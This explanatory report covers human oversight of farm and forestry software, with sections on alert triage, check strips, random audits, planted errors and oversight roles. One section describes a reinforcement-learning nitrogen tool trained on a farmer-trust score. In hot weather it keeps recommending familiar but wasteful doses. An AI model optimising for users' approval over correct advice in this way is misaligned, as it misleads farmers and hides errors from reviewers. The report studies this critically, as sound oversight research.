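An optimiser can make errors in the inventory worse, because it tends to choose stands whose estimated value is too high. Suppose ten stands all contain the same amount of timber, and the estimates have random errors of typically 20%. If the software picks the three stands with the highest estimates, those estimates will be about 21% too high on average. A forester who visits only these three may conclude that the whole inventory is too optimistic, when it is right on average. She would learn more by also visiting a few stands that the software did not pick.

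Finland also has a national database of individual trees, which could eventually support a felling plan for every tree. Harvesters would need more accurate positioning to use the database. The thesis reports that a harvester's real-time position estimate can be off by more than 2 m. At 600 trees per hectare, trees are about 4 m apart, so an error that large could make it unclear which of two neighbouring trees is marked for felling.

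### Decisions during a wildfire

US federal agencies use the Wildland Fire Decision Support System to analyse wildfires and record how they decide to respond. One of its tools simulates a fire under many possible weather sequences and maps the chance that the fire will reach each place within a certain number of days. The tool doesn't use machine learning, and it gives managers probabilities without recommending a response.

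A manager can have good reason to set such a map aside when she has information the model lacks. The vegetation data may be older than a recent fire or felling that removed much of the fuel, the wind may have changed since the analyst ran the model, or crews may have built a fire line that the simulation doesn't include. She may also have to act before the analysis is ready. An apparent error in the last map is a weaker reason. If the model gives a town a 20% chance of burning, the fire should miss it four times out of five, and evacuating the town could still be right every time.

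The agencies' records would be a poor guide to how much managers rely on these simulations. Managers also document their decisions in the system, so a completed record shows that someone used it, but not that the map influenced the decision. A manager may have chosen her plan from experience and run the simulation afterwards to support it.

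## What makes human checking work better?

Human checking can fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. A fire manager may run a simulation only to support a plan she has already chosen, while a dairy farmer may get more alerts than he can check. Several remedies seem sensible and inexpensive, but researchers have tested few of them on farms or in forests. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, airports and office work.

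### Fewer alerts, with the worst cases first

Long lists of mostly false alerts can discourage checking, and the Kentucky dairy farmers checked only about a fifth of theirs. Bausewein and colleagues point out that false alerts can also lead farmers to throw away good milk and lose confidence in the robot.

A developer can shorten the list of alerts by making better use of the same measurements. *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches* describes a mastitis model that followed milk yield and conductivity over time and raised fewer false alerts. The review also supports putting severe cases first, which the software could do by multiplying the chance that an alert is true by the value of finding the case. An alert with a 10% chance of being a severe infection worth €300 to catch would score €30, while one with a 40% chance of being a mild infection worth €40 to catch would score €16. A farmer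 with time for one check should look at the cow with the possible severe infection, even though that alert is probably false.

There is little evidence that ranking alerts improves human checking. Dominiak and Kristensen (2017), in *Prioritizing alarms from sensor-based detection models in livestock production*, reviewed 34 papers from 1995 to 2015 and concluded that the systems raised too many false alarms. Only three of the papers offered a way to prioritise alarms. There appear to be few trials of whether a ranked list helps farmers find more sick animals. Shortening the list can also hide missed cases, because nobody is sent to check the sick cows that drop off it.

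### Showing the measurements behind the advice

A farmer who sees only "spray now" can't tell whether the software has made a mistake. If the app also shows 36 hours of leaf wetness, she may remember that the sensor stands under a sprinkler.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. People missed small but important errors when they had to read a long record of the steps. With a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. The time saved is useful to an extension officer with a long queue, but people who feel surer without being more accurate may check less carefully next time.

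Checking may also work better when people form their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people judged defendants' case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and they anchored on it. A farm app could show the measurements first, ask the farmer what she would do, and then give its advice. This would take perhaps half a minute each time, which is reasonable for a spraying decision but impossible for each stem a harvester processes.

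### Letting people edit advice and record why

If a farmer can only accept or reject a fertiliser rate, most of what she knows never reaches the software. With an edit button, she can change 170 kg to 130 kg and choose "manure in March" from a list of reasons. The software can then check her new rate against the legal limit. Crop advisers have said they want to edit recommendations, but trials comparing editable farm advice with fixed advice are hard to find.

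In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one of the four groups designed a screen that separated finding errors from fixing them. A farmer who doubts a fertiliser rate but can't work out a better one could similarly pass the advice to an agronomist. This takes the agronomist's time and delays the decision, so it suits fertiliser planning better than responding to a fast epidemic.

Recording a reason for an override takes only a few seconds, but a tired user may pick the first one on the list. The records are therefore more useful for finding patterns, such as 40 farmers who all mention manure, than for judging a single override.

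### Check strips

A check strip lets a farmer see the result of the option she rejected. She follows the advice on most of the field and leaves a strip untreated, or treats it at a different rate.

A test strip usually costs the farmer little. In the German fungicide trial, four sprays raised yields by an average of 18%, so an unsprayed strip would yield about 15% less than the sprayed crop. If the strip covers 2% of the field, the farmer loses about 0.3% of her crop and saves a little fungicide. A strip with 40 kg more or less nitrogen often costs even less, because profit changes slowly near the best rate.

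A single strip is weak evidence, because its soil may be better or worse than the rest of the field. Farmers can reduce this problem by choosing the strip's position at random and combining results from many strips. If the difference between the two treatments again varies by €100 per hectare from field to field, a group with one strip on each of 25 farms would have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of €56 per hectare in a single season. With 100 farms, it would have the same chance of detecting a loss of €28. The combined results could reveal an unsuspected fault, such as a tool that recommends too little nitrogen across a whole district.

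Forestry offers fewer chances to do this. A crew can thin part of a stand to a different density, but it will take years to find out which density was better.

### What 29 random checks can show

A person who checks only recommendations that look odd will never learn how many wrong ones look normal. She can estimate this by checking recommendations at random. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, each random check has a 90% chance of landing on a correct one, so the chance that *n* checks find no error is 0.9ⁿ. For 29 checks this is 4.7%, which leaves just over a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

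| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Chance that 29 checks find no error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 299 |
| 2% | 56% | 149 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 14 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 29 is good evidence against an error rate well above 10%, because a tool that bad would rarely pass. But it is poor evidence that the tool is excellent, since a tool that is wrong one time in 20 would pass almost a quarter of the time.

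After a clean sample, the chance that a tool's error rate is below 10% also depends on how common bad tools are, so it is not necessarily 95%. Suppose nine in ten apps on the market are wrong 10% of the time, and the tenth is wrong 1% of the time. After 29 checks that found no errors, there would still be a 36% chance that the app was one of the bad ones.

The calculation assumes that the person recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, a 10% error rate looks like 5%, and she needs 59 checks instead of 29. It also assumes that the sample is random and the software stays the same. Checking 29 recommendations from one wet week reveals little about how the software performs in a drought, and an update may make the old sample irrelevant. If a disastrous error occurs once in 1,000 recommendations, 29 checks have only a 3% chance of including one.

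At ten minutes each, 29 checks take almost five hours, which is manageable for an adviser with 50 farms. A farmer who gets three spraying recommendations a year would need almost ten years to collect the sample, so this is a job for advisers and software companies.

### Planting known errors

Reviewers who rarely see an error become more likely to miss one. Many airports deal with this by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Security officers learn whether they spotted the weapon, and managers can measure the officers' performance.

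Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a simpler version with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in only 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on these, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind the researchers planted more often. Planting doubled doses might therefore make an extension officer better at catching doubled doses but no better at noticing the wrong pest.

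Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a similar benefit among people who label medical images online. The labellers were looking for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. They missed fewer when half of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did. But this also shifted the balance between misses and false alarms, and a reviewer who becomes too suspicious will wrongly reject more good advice.

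Planting known errors in some drafts would have filled the main gap in the Ghana study, which could not measure how many bad drafts the officers missed. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81%. A test of that size can identify someone who approves everything, but it is too imprecise to rank careful officers.

At the rate in the student experiment, planted cases would add 20% to the workload. The software would also have to stop every planted draft from reaching a farmer, even if the officer approved it. The method suits desk review much better than work in a barn, where a planted alert would send the farmer to check another healthy cow.

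### Sending only some cases to a person

Checking every recommendation wastes time on safe ones and tires the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking all nine figures in a draft takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

In a test from the same work, an AI model did the reviewing. It caught 32% of planted errors when it could check one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first check found by far the most errors because the model used it on a suspicious figure. People may behave differently, but for a pesticide recommendation it seems sensible to check the crop and the dose first.

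Software can send a person the cases where its confidence is lowest, which some participants in the grading workshops wanted. This works only if those are the cases it is most likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For a service with 1,000 cases a week, that is a difference of 96 reviews, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss.

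People who review only the cases an AI flags can miss its confident errors, such as a chatbot's fluent answer based on a foreign label. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food-aid programme, compared reviewing only flagged cases with a combined approach that also used ordinary review to find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases and 25 met it with the combined approach. When the AI detected every error that AI could find, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined approach therefore depended less on the AI.

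A farm advisory service could send a person the recommendations with a high chance of error, those that could do serious harm, and a small random sample of the rest. A person should review any recommendation to use a highly toxic pesticide or carry out irreversible felling, even when the software gives it a high confidence score.

### Teaching software what farmers trust

Another approach changes the advice so that farmers are more likely to accept it. Wang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Integrating Trust Modeling into Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, did this for nitrogen on maize. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. Here it practised in a computer simulation of a field in Iowa, and one part of its score represented farmers' trust:

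trust = ability × benevolence × integrity.

The researchers based the formula on 54 usable responses to a farmer survey. Ability rises with yield but falls as a plan departs from what the farmers considered normal, which was about 196 kg of nitrogen per hectare in two or three applications, preferably in April and May. Integrity is always 1 because the researchers assumed that a reputable independent team built the system and explained it clearly.

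The benevolence score depends on *L*, the nitrate that leaches from the soil in kilograms per hectare:

benevolence = exp[−((*L* − 0.14) ÷ 0.1)²].

Benevolence is highest when 0.14 kg of nitrate leaches, the amount lost under the plan that farmers liked best. Plans that lose more or less than this score lower, and a plan with no leaching would score only about one-seventh of the maximum. The researchers reasoned that farmers may see a plan with very little leaching as putting the environment ahead of their income.

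The rest of the score, called the reward, was the value of the crop minus the cost of fertiliser and a penalty for leaching. The software searched for plans that did well on both trust and reward, and the researchers picked one by weighting the two equally.

In normal weather, this worked quite well. The plan needed two applications, compared with eight in a plan made without the trust score, and its reward was only $16 per hectare lower. At the study's price of $3 per application, the saved labour would more than cover the difference. But the developers could have included labour in the reward directly. They did so for another plan, which needed three applications and earned the highest net income of the five plans in the survey.

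The trouble appears when the weather changes. The researchers ran the simulation again with temperatures 5°C higher, which roughly halved the yield.

| At 5°C warmer | With the trust score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 190 | 60 |
| Yield (kg/ha) | 4,901 | 4,873 |
| Reward ($/ha) | 792 | 981 |
| Trust score | 0.33 | almost 0 |

The extra 130 kg of nitrogen cost $195 and produced 28 kg more maize, worth about $6. The software kept recommending it because it had learned from the trust score, which still favoured the amount farmers normally use, even in conditions where that amount was wrong. A farmer would probably find nothing odd about 190 kg, so this error would also be hard for her to catch.

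Nobody asked farmers to rate the new plan, so it isn't clear that they would trust it. The formula also fails for the human expert's plan. After the researchers explained all five plans, farmers trusted the expert's most, rating it 3.67 out of 5, but the formula gives it 0.01. Wang and colleagues suggest that farmers trusted human expertise in general, without looking closely at the plan.

Trust and preference also moved in opposite directions when farmers learned where the expert's plan came from and what it would earn. Their trust in the plan rose from 3.42 to 3.67, while their preference for it fell from 3.13 to 2.91. Many said net income had changed their preferences. A formula fitted to one set of answers can't show whether a farmer will act on trust or preference.

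Wang and colleagues accept that the model works poorly in extreme weather and propose a larger survey and a version that adapts to the climate. A simpler solution would be to treat some habits, such as making no more than three applications, as practical limits and let the crop's needs determine the amount. The app could then explain why this year's rate is unusually low.

### Learning from overrides that were wrong

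Retraining software on users' overrides, as if each one were a correction, can make good software worse. In the earlier invented case, the reviewer cut the errors in 1,000 recommendations from 100 to 85, so a new model that copied her final decisions perfectly would be wrong 8.5% of the time, slightly better than the original 10%.

When only 20 of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewer raised the number of errors to 57, so retraining on her decisions could raise the error rate from 2% to 5.7%. She would then override the software less often, because it would make the same mistakes she does. The company would see a rising acceptance rate and might conclude that the product had improved. Similarly, if an operator habitually removes sound butts, a cutting computer that learns from those cuts could start to classify these stems as rotten.

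Collecting more opinions doesn't always help. In laboratory data analysed by Epping and colleagues, people missed 51% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and a majority vote of seven people missed slightly more. The gap between the majority vote and the individuals widens quickly as the individuals get worse. If seven officers each have a 40% chance of recognising a disease, and their errors are independent, the majority will recognise it only 29% of the time.

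Epping and colleagues found that it helped to ask people how likely a cell was to be cancerous, instead of asking for a yes or no, and to use images with known answers to correct a general tendency to guess too low. Image models trained on the corrected labels detected more of the rare cells. A farm service could do something similar if it had enough cases with laboratory results.

An override shows only what the user preferred, so the safest policy is to treat it as unverified until evidence such as a virus test, a sawmill's grade or a check strip shows whether the user was right. The company should also test each new version on verified cases that it never used for training. This is slower and more expensive than learning from every click.

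### Who monitors, who decides and who can switch it off

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop". A farmer who approves each spray is in the loop, while one who watches an automatic irrigation system and steps in when something goes wrong is on the loop. An adviser who sets a tool's aims and reviews its results across 50 farms is over the loop.

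Gaube and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs, systemic oversight means looking for repeated faults, and compliance oversight means enforcing rules and contracts. At each level, somebody has to monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The table shows one way a farm and a logging crew might divide this work.

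| Role | Wheat farm with a spraying app | Logging crew |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor each recommendation | The farmer, or the worker driving the sprayer | The harvester operator |
| Decide what to do | The farmer | The operator for defects, and the wood buyer for prices and lengths |
| Look for repeated errors | An adviser with records from many farms | The contractor, using hand measurements and mill grades |
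| Check the rules | Whoever signs the spray record | Whoever compares the felling with the permit |
| Switch the system off | The farmer for her fields, and the software company for all users | The operator on his machine, and the contractor on all machines |

The person who finds a fault may not be able to stop it. An adviser who finds an app recommending a banned product can phone his clients, but only the company can withdraw the advice from everyone. A contract could name someone at the company who must respond to such reports within a day. A hired worker who sees that the sprayer is in the wrong field should be allowed to stop it before asking the farmer.

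Giving two people the same job can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread across two official overseers. A farmer and her adviser might similarly each assume that the other has read the pesticide label, so one of them should be assigned that task in writing.

Switching the software off is useful only if people can work without it. A farmer could go back to written disease thresholds, and an operator could choose log lengths with preset buttons. But an operator who has followed the computer for two years may be slow and inaccurate at first, so a crew might occasionally practise with the suggestions turned off.
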